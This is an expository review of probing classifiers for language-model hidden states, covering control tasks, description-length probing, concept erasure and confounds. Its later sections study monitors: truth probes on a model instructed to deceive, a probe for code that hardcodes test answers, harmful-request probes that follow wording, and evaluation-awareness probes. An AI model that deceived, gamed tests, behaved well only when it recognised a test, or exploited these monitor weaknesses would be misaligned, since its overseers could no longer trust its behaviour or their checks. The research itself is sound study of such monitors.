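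The same limit applies to Hewitt and Liang's original control. If the true statements in a dataset are usually longer than the false ones, a probe could score well by detecting length. Random labels for each word have little to do with length, so the control score could be low and selectivity high even though the probe had learned nothing about truth. High selectivity is therefore evidence against memorisation by the probe, but not evidence that the real labels vary independently of other features.

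*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of all the probes compared, so the method ranked worst, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the hidden states. The labels are random, but they depend on word identity, which hidden states encode. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can recognise words in a given layer. Hewitt and Liang rely on this dependence when they use selectivity to compare layers.

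### Why an unlimited probe measures the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be simple. They defined the goal of probing as estimating how much information a hidden state R gives about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the hidden state, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is called mutual information. Researchers can't calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, in bits, can never be lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information:

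I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss of the probe

A better probe has a lower loss, which brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because an accurate prediction requires the information to be in the representation in either case.

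They then showed that this definition has an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, a calculation on some data can't add information about anything outside the data. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the sentence S, so taken together they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does:

I(T; hidden states) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, then in principle the sentence can be recovered from its hidden states, so the two carry the same amount of information about the labels. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild, since two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. A perfect probe on BERT's hidden states would then do exactly as well as a perfect classifier on the sentence itself. A perfect probe on an untrained network would also do as well, provided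 that the network's hidden states are different for every sentence. The probe's score would therefore measure how predictable the labels are from English text, not what BERT had learned.

They also measured how much information a multilingual BERT adds to fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For English part of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on labelling grammatical relations, but by at most 12%.

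In Turkish, BERT's gain over fastText on part of speech was −0.13 bits. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's hidden states identify the word and so contain all the information that fastText provides. Each probe was the best of 50 trained deep networks, but the probes still could not extract all of that information from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this problem and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

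They also objected to control tasks. The ideal solver for the part-of-speech control is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly, yet learning a language involves a lot of memorising, starting with its vocabulary.

The information-theoretic argument is sound if the question is whether information is present at all, but it nearly always is. Most researchers who use probes want to know whether the model has put the information into a form that later layers, or a simple monitor, could use. Alain and Bengio made the same distinction with their photograph of a lion. Limiting the probe makes sense when the question includes how easily the information can be extracted, and researchers then need a way to measure that ease.

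### Measuring ease by description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured it as the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p = 0.95.

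Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, however, and the message has to account for that. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any probe. Both then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With n labels from K classes and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

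L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states), for i = 1 to S − 1

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step.

Description length depends on how many examples a probe needs to reach its accuracy, as well as on the accuracy itself. For example, suppose there are eight labels from two classes, in blocks that end at examples 2, 4 and 8. The first two labels take 2 bits to encode. If the property is easy to read, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the next block and 0.95 in the last one, for a total of about 2.9 bits. If it is hard to read, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of about 6.1 bits. Probes trained on all eight examples could reach the same final accuracy in both cases.

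Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. ELMo's layer 0 holds word embeddings, which ignore context. Accuracy is in percent, and online code length is in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
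| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, since embeddings identify the word almost perfectly and a word's real tag sometimes depends on context. But the code for the arbitrary tags was much longer, because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. At layers 1 and 2, accuracies differed by 6 to 8 points and code lengths by a factor of more than five. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

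A second version, variational coding, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels, so it penalizes complicated probes directly. Training also removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. The probe's last two layers each kept between 33 and 75 input units for real tags, and between 137 and 481 for control tags. The two codes mostly gave similar results, although the first measures effort by the amount of data and the second by the size of the probe.

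Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For labelling phrases, accuracy at layer 1 was 86.4% with trained ELMo and 77.6% with a version that had random weights above the embeddings, while the online code lengths were 570,000 and 1,081,000 bits. For coreference at layer 2, however, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300 bits).

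These code lengths still depend on the design of the probe and how it is trained, so they don't measure the model alone. A short code also can't show which feature the probe uses. If sentence length predicts the labels and is easy to read from the hidden states, a probe can learn to use it from a few examples, and the code will be short.

### Controls for a difference between two sets of texts

This problem is especially serious when the label is the set that a text came from. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies benchmark contamination, where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. If training leaves a trace of familiarity in the hidden states, a probe might separate suspect questions from a reference set that the model has never seen. But the probe can also use any other difference between the sets. WikiMIA, a dataset often used to test such methods, takes its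 "seen" and "unseen" texts from different periods, so their topics and vocabulary also differ.

Braun extended control tasks to this setting by using two controls. One replaces the set labels with random labels and repeats the whole analysis, mainly to catch errors in the pipeline. The other trains a classifier on "nuisance" features, which should not depend on whether the model has seen the texts. These include averaged word embeddings, short character sequences, length and punctuation, and how predictable each text is to a separate language model. Excess separability at layer ℓ is the probe's advantage over that classifier:

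Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_nuis

BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sets. A positive Δ_ℓ means the probe separates the sets better than the listed nuisance features do, though an unlisted feature of the text could still explain the difference.

The subtraction was badly misleading in simulations. With 96 nuisance features, the control classifier scored 0.652. With 1,200 features and the same number of texts, it had more weights to estimate and scored only 0.570. The weaker control made the probe's advantage look larger. The simulated data contained no contamination, but a test based on the largest Δ_ℓ of any layer falsely reported contamination in 3% of runs with 96 features and 99% with 1,200.

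Braun replaced this with a test of how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. Each layer gets a weight w_ℓ, and the weights add up to zero, so the control score cancels:

Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_nuis) = Σ w_ℓ BA_ℓ

Differences in wording can also become easier or harder to read with depth. To correct for this, the method splits the reference set into two groups that differ in surface features, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts that "placebo" score:

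T = Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_ℓ^placebo)

The model should have seen neither group, so the placebo estimates the effect of wording alone.

On WikiMIA, the nuisance classifier reached about 0.86 without using the model under test, so Braun declined to give a verdict. He then compared training and validation texts from the Pile, a public text collection, using two models trained on it. The nuisance classifier scored close to chance, between 0.490 and 0.521, and he found no contamination in any of the four tests.

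The most direct test used models that earlier researchers had trained on data containing 7 or 50 copies of a random part of a benchmark. One of four comparisons looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 copies, where any signal should be weaker than for 50. The placebo score also varied a lot with how the reference set was split. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reported no detection. The models may still represent familiarity in a way that a linear probe at these positions can't detect, or too weakly for the test to pick up.

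## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A probe can pass every control described so far and still detect information that has no effect on what the model does. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

### Three claims about a hidden state

Saying that a model "represents" a property can mean any of three things. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took these three meanings from the philosophy of cognitive science and proposed a test for each.

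| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Information: the hidden states carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on held-out data |
| Use: the model uses this information in its task | Removing the information, and nothing else, makes the output worse in an expected way |
| Misrepresentation: a hidden state has the property wrong | Correcting the information, and nothing else, makes the output better in an expected way |

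A change in the output suggests that the model used the erased information only if the output changes in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If erasing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the output instead changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

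The test for use has two practical difficulties. First, nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the edit to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. Second, the edit must leave other information alone, so probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before, but researchers can't list every other property. Harding therefore treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

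To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because its hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would edit the hidden state until probes labelled the word a noun, then check whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence. This requires writing in a new value, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did for relative clauses. Most experiments only remove information, so they test use but not misrepresentation. A wrong answer doesn't establish misrepresentation either, because a model instructed to lie could represent a statement's truth correctly and still answer wrongly.

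### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode a property that their training task doesn't require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. They also trained encoders on an equally large sample of the ordinary data.

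Probes with one hidden layer then predicted the tense of new sentences. For an LSTM that averaged its states over the sentence, probe accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, compared with 50% by chance. Ravichander and colleagues ran the same test on whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. Across four encoders and three properties, accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 points between the two kinds of training.

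Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the encoders started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy dropped to between 61% and 71%, which was still above chance and about the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. A random half of the strings contained an inserted "c", which a probe could detect well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", which suggests that spare capacity makes networks more likely to encode irrelevant information.

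The ordinary encoders may still have used tense, but we can't tell from a probe's accuracy, because it is about the same whether or not the task requires the property.

### How concept erasure works

The usual way to remove a property is concept erasure, which alters hidden states so that a linear probe can no longer predict it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It begins by training a linear probe with weights w, and then removes the part of each hidden state that lies along w:

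h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Now w·h′ = 0 for every hidden state, so this probe gives them all the same score. A different probe may still succeed, so INLP trains a new one on the edited states, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new probe beats guessing the most common class.

The four hidden states from the first worked example show how this can remove too much. The table compares one round of INLP with two other methods.

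| Hidden state | Class | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | positive | (1,−1) | (0,1) | (2,1) |
| (2,2) | positive | (0,0) | (0,2) | (1,2) |
| (1,1) | negative | (0,0) | (0,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,2) | negative | (−1,1) | (0,2) | (1,2) |

INLP typically uses the probe that separates the classes by the widest margin, and here that probe has weights (1,1). After one round, a new probe with weights (1,−1) still classifies three of the four states correctly. A second round removes that direction and leaves every state at (0,0). This also erases the second entry, which had the same values in both classes.

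Mean projection instead removes the difference-of-means direction, which is (2,0) in this example. One step is enough, and it leaves the second entry unchanged. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect in word embeddings as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the space less.

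*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so classes with equal average states also have equal average scores. Under a convex loss such as the logistic loss, spreading the scores around their average can't reduce the expected loss, so the probe does no better than one that gives every state the same score.

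Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE gives a formula for the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the hidden states. The matrix W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original state. In the example, this lowers the first entry by 1 for positive states and raises it by 1 for negative ones. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 3.5 for mean projection.

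These guarantees cover only linear probes. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal class averages don't always bring a linear probe's AUROC to 0.5. If the positive examples score 0, 0 and 3 and the negative ones all score 1, both averages are 1, but the AUROC is 1/3 because the positive example scores higher in only a third of the positive-negative pairs.

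### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to compare what a probe can read with what BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer's hidden states and measured the change in BERT's predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main comparison, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

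| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
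| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted the starts and ends of phrases much better than guessing, but erasing either property did not harm BERT's final prediction. This clearly shows that a probe can decode information that the final prediction doesn't depend on. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

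The changes also depended on the kind of word. In a version of the test that hid the target word, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT more often predicted nouns and verbs where short grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. Harding's test for use requires this sort of expected change.

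Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at earlier layers. With the target word visible, probes could read the 12 part-of-speech tags with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing the tags did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered performance by about 41 points. Tenney and colleagues had associated part of speech with BERT's early layers. The layers where a probe can read a property can therefore differ from those where the model most depends on it.

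The results for grammatical relations are harder to trust. INLP removed 738 directions from hidden states with only 768 entries, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with several erasure methods. The table gives word accuracy in percent, which was 94.1% before erasure.

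| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than the erasure in two of the three cases, so those two results provide no evidence that the model uses the information. LEACE reduced accuracy by only 4 to 23 points, but its random controls had almost no effect. Mean projection gave a similar pattern, with drops of 7 to 29 points. BERT's word predictions seem to depend on something these edits remove, though much less than the first study's figures implied.

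Both studies also gave the true labels back to the edited model and retrained its output layer. After LEACE, this raised accuracy to about 97% for all three properties, which was higher than the original model's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels helped by 3 to 4 points even without erasure, so recovery doesn't prove that the edit removed only the intended property.

### Erasing a property also removes its correlates

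A random control can show that the erased directions matter more than typical ones, but not which property makes them matter. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that erasure can damage a model's predictions even if the model never used the erased property.

Their proof assumes conditions that should favour the probe. The property has its own entries in the hidden state, and these alone separate the classes perfectly. But if other features also help separate the examples nearest the boundary, a probe trained to maximise the margin will give those features some weight too. Removing the probe's direction then also removes part of what the researcher meant to keep.

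Suppose a hidden state has one entry for profession and one for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first entry alone. Profession and gender are correlated in the training data, so the gender probe learns the weights (1,2) instead of (0,1). Two people with the same profession but different genders have hidden states (1,3) and (1,−3). Removing the probe's direction changes these to (−0.4, 0.2) and (2,−1). The classifier now predicts different professions for them, so an edit meant to remove gender has made a fair classifier depend on gender.

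Kumar and colleagues checked this with classifiers trained not to use the property. In one task, a RoBERTa model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never". All the training examples had the same value for that property, so training gave the classifier no reason to rely on it. Erasing the property with INLP should therefore not have changed the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two Twitter tasks with correlated labels, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the property.

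These experiments ran INLP for many rounds and came before LEACE. A smaller edit should do less damage to other information, but the theorem behind LEACE implies that it can't avoid the problem. To hide a property from every linear probe, an edit must make the average hidden state the same in every class. Any other feature that a linear probe can read then also has the same average in every class. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, and the hidden states encode length linearly, erasing truth must also erase the average difference in length. If performance then drops, the cause could be the loss of either the truth information or the length difference.

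More recent work tries to measure such side effects. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores each intervention on how completely it changes the target property and on how little it changes other properties. An intervention's overall "reliability" is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare four interventions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. As with Harding's control condition, the reliability score depends on which other properties the researchers think to check.

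### Splitting a truth probe into features

Another approach is to break a probe's direction into parts and test which ones affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". The statements covered six subjects, such as cities and inventors, in ordinary and negated forms. The probe read the layer 20 hidden state at the end of the prompt and separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

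To split the direction, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which measures how strongly it is present. Tiwari and colleagues ranked this dictionary's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how much a small change in its activation would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

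They then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state and counted how often the answer flipped. "Shared" features were near the top of both rankings, while "probe-only" features were near the top only for alignment with the probe. In five runs with 23 features per group, removing shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Removing the largest shared set in the main comparison, which had 54 features, flipped 27%. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5%, and random features still 1.0%.

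A further comparison used 16 features per group. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model's answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

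The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment doesn't depend on how strongly a feature activates, so a feature can point in the probe's direction and still be weak or absent in most hidden states. The researchers took activation into account when choosing the group in the first row. They chose it to reproduce the probe's score, without using the model's answers, and it flipped more answers than any other group.

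The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's output, but the probe's weights alone did not identify the important features. Those weights can also be arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues left logistic-regression probes out of the main analysis because changing the penalty on large weights produced almost entirely different top features, even though training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%.

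It's also unclear what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This imbalance is partly because the model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33% after the removal, so the model did not become more honest. Features that carried only a general preference for the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

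The method of removal adds to this uncertainty because subtracting a feature completely also removes its average contribution. This can push every answer in the same direction even if the model doesn't use the feature's variation between statements. Setting each feature to its average value would test that variation more directly. The prompt stayed the same with and without the removal, so differences in wording can't explain the flips, but the features could still concern truth, deception or a preference for one answer.

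The main results come from one model, one layer and one task. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-8B, with a probe for code that passes visible tests by hardcoding the answers. There, the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing the selected features barely changed the probe's predictions on the original hidden states. They concluded that these features couldn't support a causal claim.

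## How can a probe score well by reading a correlate?

A linear probe learns to put weight on anything in the hidden states that helps predict its labels. If a correlate of the target property is easier to read than the property itself, the probe can do well on held-out data while its scores depend almost entirely on the correlate. A model with two features is enough to show this.

### A model with two features

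Suppose that every hidden state has the form

h = a·y·u + b·c·v

Here y is the target property and c is a nuisance feature, such as whether a prompt is a multiple-choice question. Both are +1 or −1, and the two values of y are equally common. The directions u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and a and b set how strongly each feature appears. In the training data, c equals y with probability p.

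Among positive examples, c averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the average hidden state is a·u + b(2p − 1)·v. The average for negative examples is the exact opposite. The difference-of-means direction is therefore

θ = 2a·u + 2b(2p − 1)·v

With a = 1, b = 3 and p = 0.9, this is 2u + 4.8v, and the score of a hidden state is

θ·h = 2y + 14.4c

The second term always outweighs the first, so the probe's answer is always c. That answer is right for 90% of the training examples and 90% of held-out examples from the same source. On new data where c is independent of y, accuracy drops to 50%. If c usually disagrees with y, with p = 0.1, accuracy is 10%.

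If a = 0 instead, the hidden states contain information about the target only through c. The direction becomes 4.8v, the score becomes 14.4c, and training accuracy is still 90%. A researcher who sees only the training accuracy can't tell whether the model represents the target.

A weak correlation can be enough. In general, the score is 2a²y + 2b²(2p − 1)c, so the probe follows c whenever b²(2p − 1) is greater than a². With a = 1 and b = 3, this holds for any p above 5/9, or about 0.56.

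Other linear classifiers can weight u more heavily. When a = 1, u alone separates the classes perfectly, and logistic regression with a very light penalty learns this from the 10% of examples where c and y differ. A heavy penalty moves its weights back towards the difference of means. Without any mismatched examples, logistic regression cannot distinguish the features and gives v three times the weight of u, because v varies three times as much.

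| Probe | a | p in training | Training accuracy | Accuracy when c is independent of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Difference of means | 0 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Logistic regression, very light penalty | 1 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, very light penalty | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

AUROC on the new data would distinguish the top two rows. It is 0.75 when a = 1, because the small term 2y still puts examples with the same c in the right order, and 0.5 when a = 0.

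Real hidden states are noisier than this, and a few mismatched examples may not be enough. The proof by Kumar and colleagues implies that mismatched examples help most when they are among the hard examples near the boundary. Many studies have no mismatched examples because each class comes from its own dataset, so anything that differs consistently between the datasets has p = 1.

### Harmful requests and word counts

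Several research groups have proposed probes that detect harmful requests from a model's hidden states. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes) on the last layer's hidden state at the last token, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98%.

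They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each class by multiplying together how common each word or short phrase is in that class. Without a language model, it predicted the labels from wording alone with accuracy between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

This result shows that the probe could have relied on wording, but not that it did. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same distinction for models that judge the logical relation between two sentences. A classifier that sees only one of the sentences can often guess the answer, but models given both mostly succeeded on examples designed so that this shortcut fails.

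To find out what their probes depended on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it rephrase the harmless versions. These are the probes' accuracies, in percent, for prompts based on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless training data:

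| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

An accuracy of 24.4% in the middle column means that the probe classified about three quarters of the harmless prompts as harmful. In the two-feature model, the edit changed y but not c, and the probe's predictions mostly followed c. Particular words also affected the predictions. The probes misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

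The recovery in the last column is harder to interpret, because the probes may simply have tended to label unfamiliar text harmless. Probes trained on other harmful datasets correctly classified 79% to 95% of prompts from a new harmless set, but only 0% to 31% of those from HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts. A score of 0% means the probe labelled every HarmBench prompt harmless. This could mean that its scores no longer separated harmful from harmless prompts, or only that they had all shifted past the threshold.

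Changing the classifier or the layer didn't solve the problem. Logistic regression and a small neural network also scored only about 23% to 30% on the harmless prompts with the original phrasing. The model predicts this result for p = 1, where nothing in the training data could teach a classifier to prefer the target. Probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, before the language models had done much processing.

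When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models can therefore assess harm, but asking them changes the prompt. Their hidden states might contain less information about harm after an ordinary request than after a question about it.

### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used difference-of-means probes to look for this ability in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they used for most of their work separated test prompts from real use with an AUROC of 0.816. The AUROC was 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number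 of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions.

From this comparison, they concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and was not just exploiting spurious correlations. But length and special characters are crude measures of format, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also gave test-like scores to maths questions in datasets of real use when the questions resembled benchmark problems. The AUROC may be slightly inflated as well, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on the same dataset.

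Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual) separately, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark-format tests were questions from standard benchmarks, and the casual real-use prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For real-use prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For casual tests, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

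The table shows the percentage of each set that two logistic-regression probes classed as tests, at layer 24.

| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests and casual real use | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

In the first probe's training data, context and format always matched. When the two conflicted, the probe followed format almost every time, at every layer reported. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova sampled the ShareGPT messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions. Formal style doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without added structure.

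The 94.5% shows that the probe's answer depends on format, but the probe could be detecting either the format itself or the model's awareness of being tested, which the format could have caused. A user's question rewritten with four lettered options looks like a test to a human reader too. If the model also inferred from the layout that it was being tested, a probe for evaluation awareness would flag the question, and this may not be a mistake. Similarly, a single line of dialogue from MuTual gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so the 0.0% for casual tests may not be a failure.

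The second probe may also have succeeded by recognising where the prompts came from. Each of the four sets has its own origin, and the test prompts came from the same sets as the training prompts. A probe could score just as well by learning to recognise MuTual dialogue and original benchmark questions as "tests", and ShareGPT messages and machine-written rewrites as "real use". Devbunova takes the result as evidence that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. Holding out a whole source from each context would test that claim more strictly.

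Devbunova didn't test the probe that Nguyen and colleagues built. Their model was larger, their probe averaged over all tokens, and some of their training examples were pairs with the same question but different answers. Her results weaken the evidence for evaluation awareness that comes from datasets where tests and real use look different, but she says she isn't claiming that models lack it.

Later work still uses such datasets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts real conversations from the WildChat dataset with prompts from three benchmarks. Its probes reached a peak AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, but their scores had almost no correlation with how much the models' outputs mentioned being tested. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states made such mentions more common, which is better evidence of a link to evaluation than the AUROC. However, a direction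 that represents benchmark format might have the same effect if models associate that format with tests.

### When the label is the dataset

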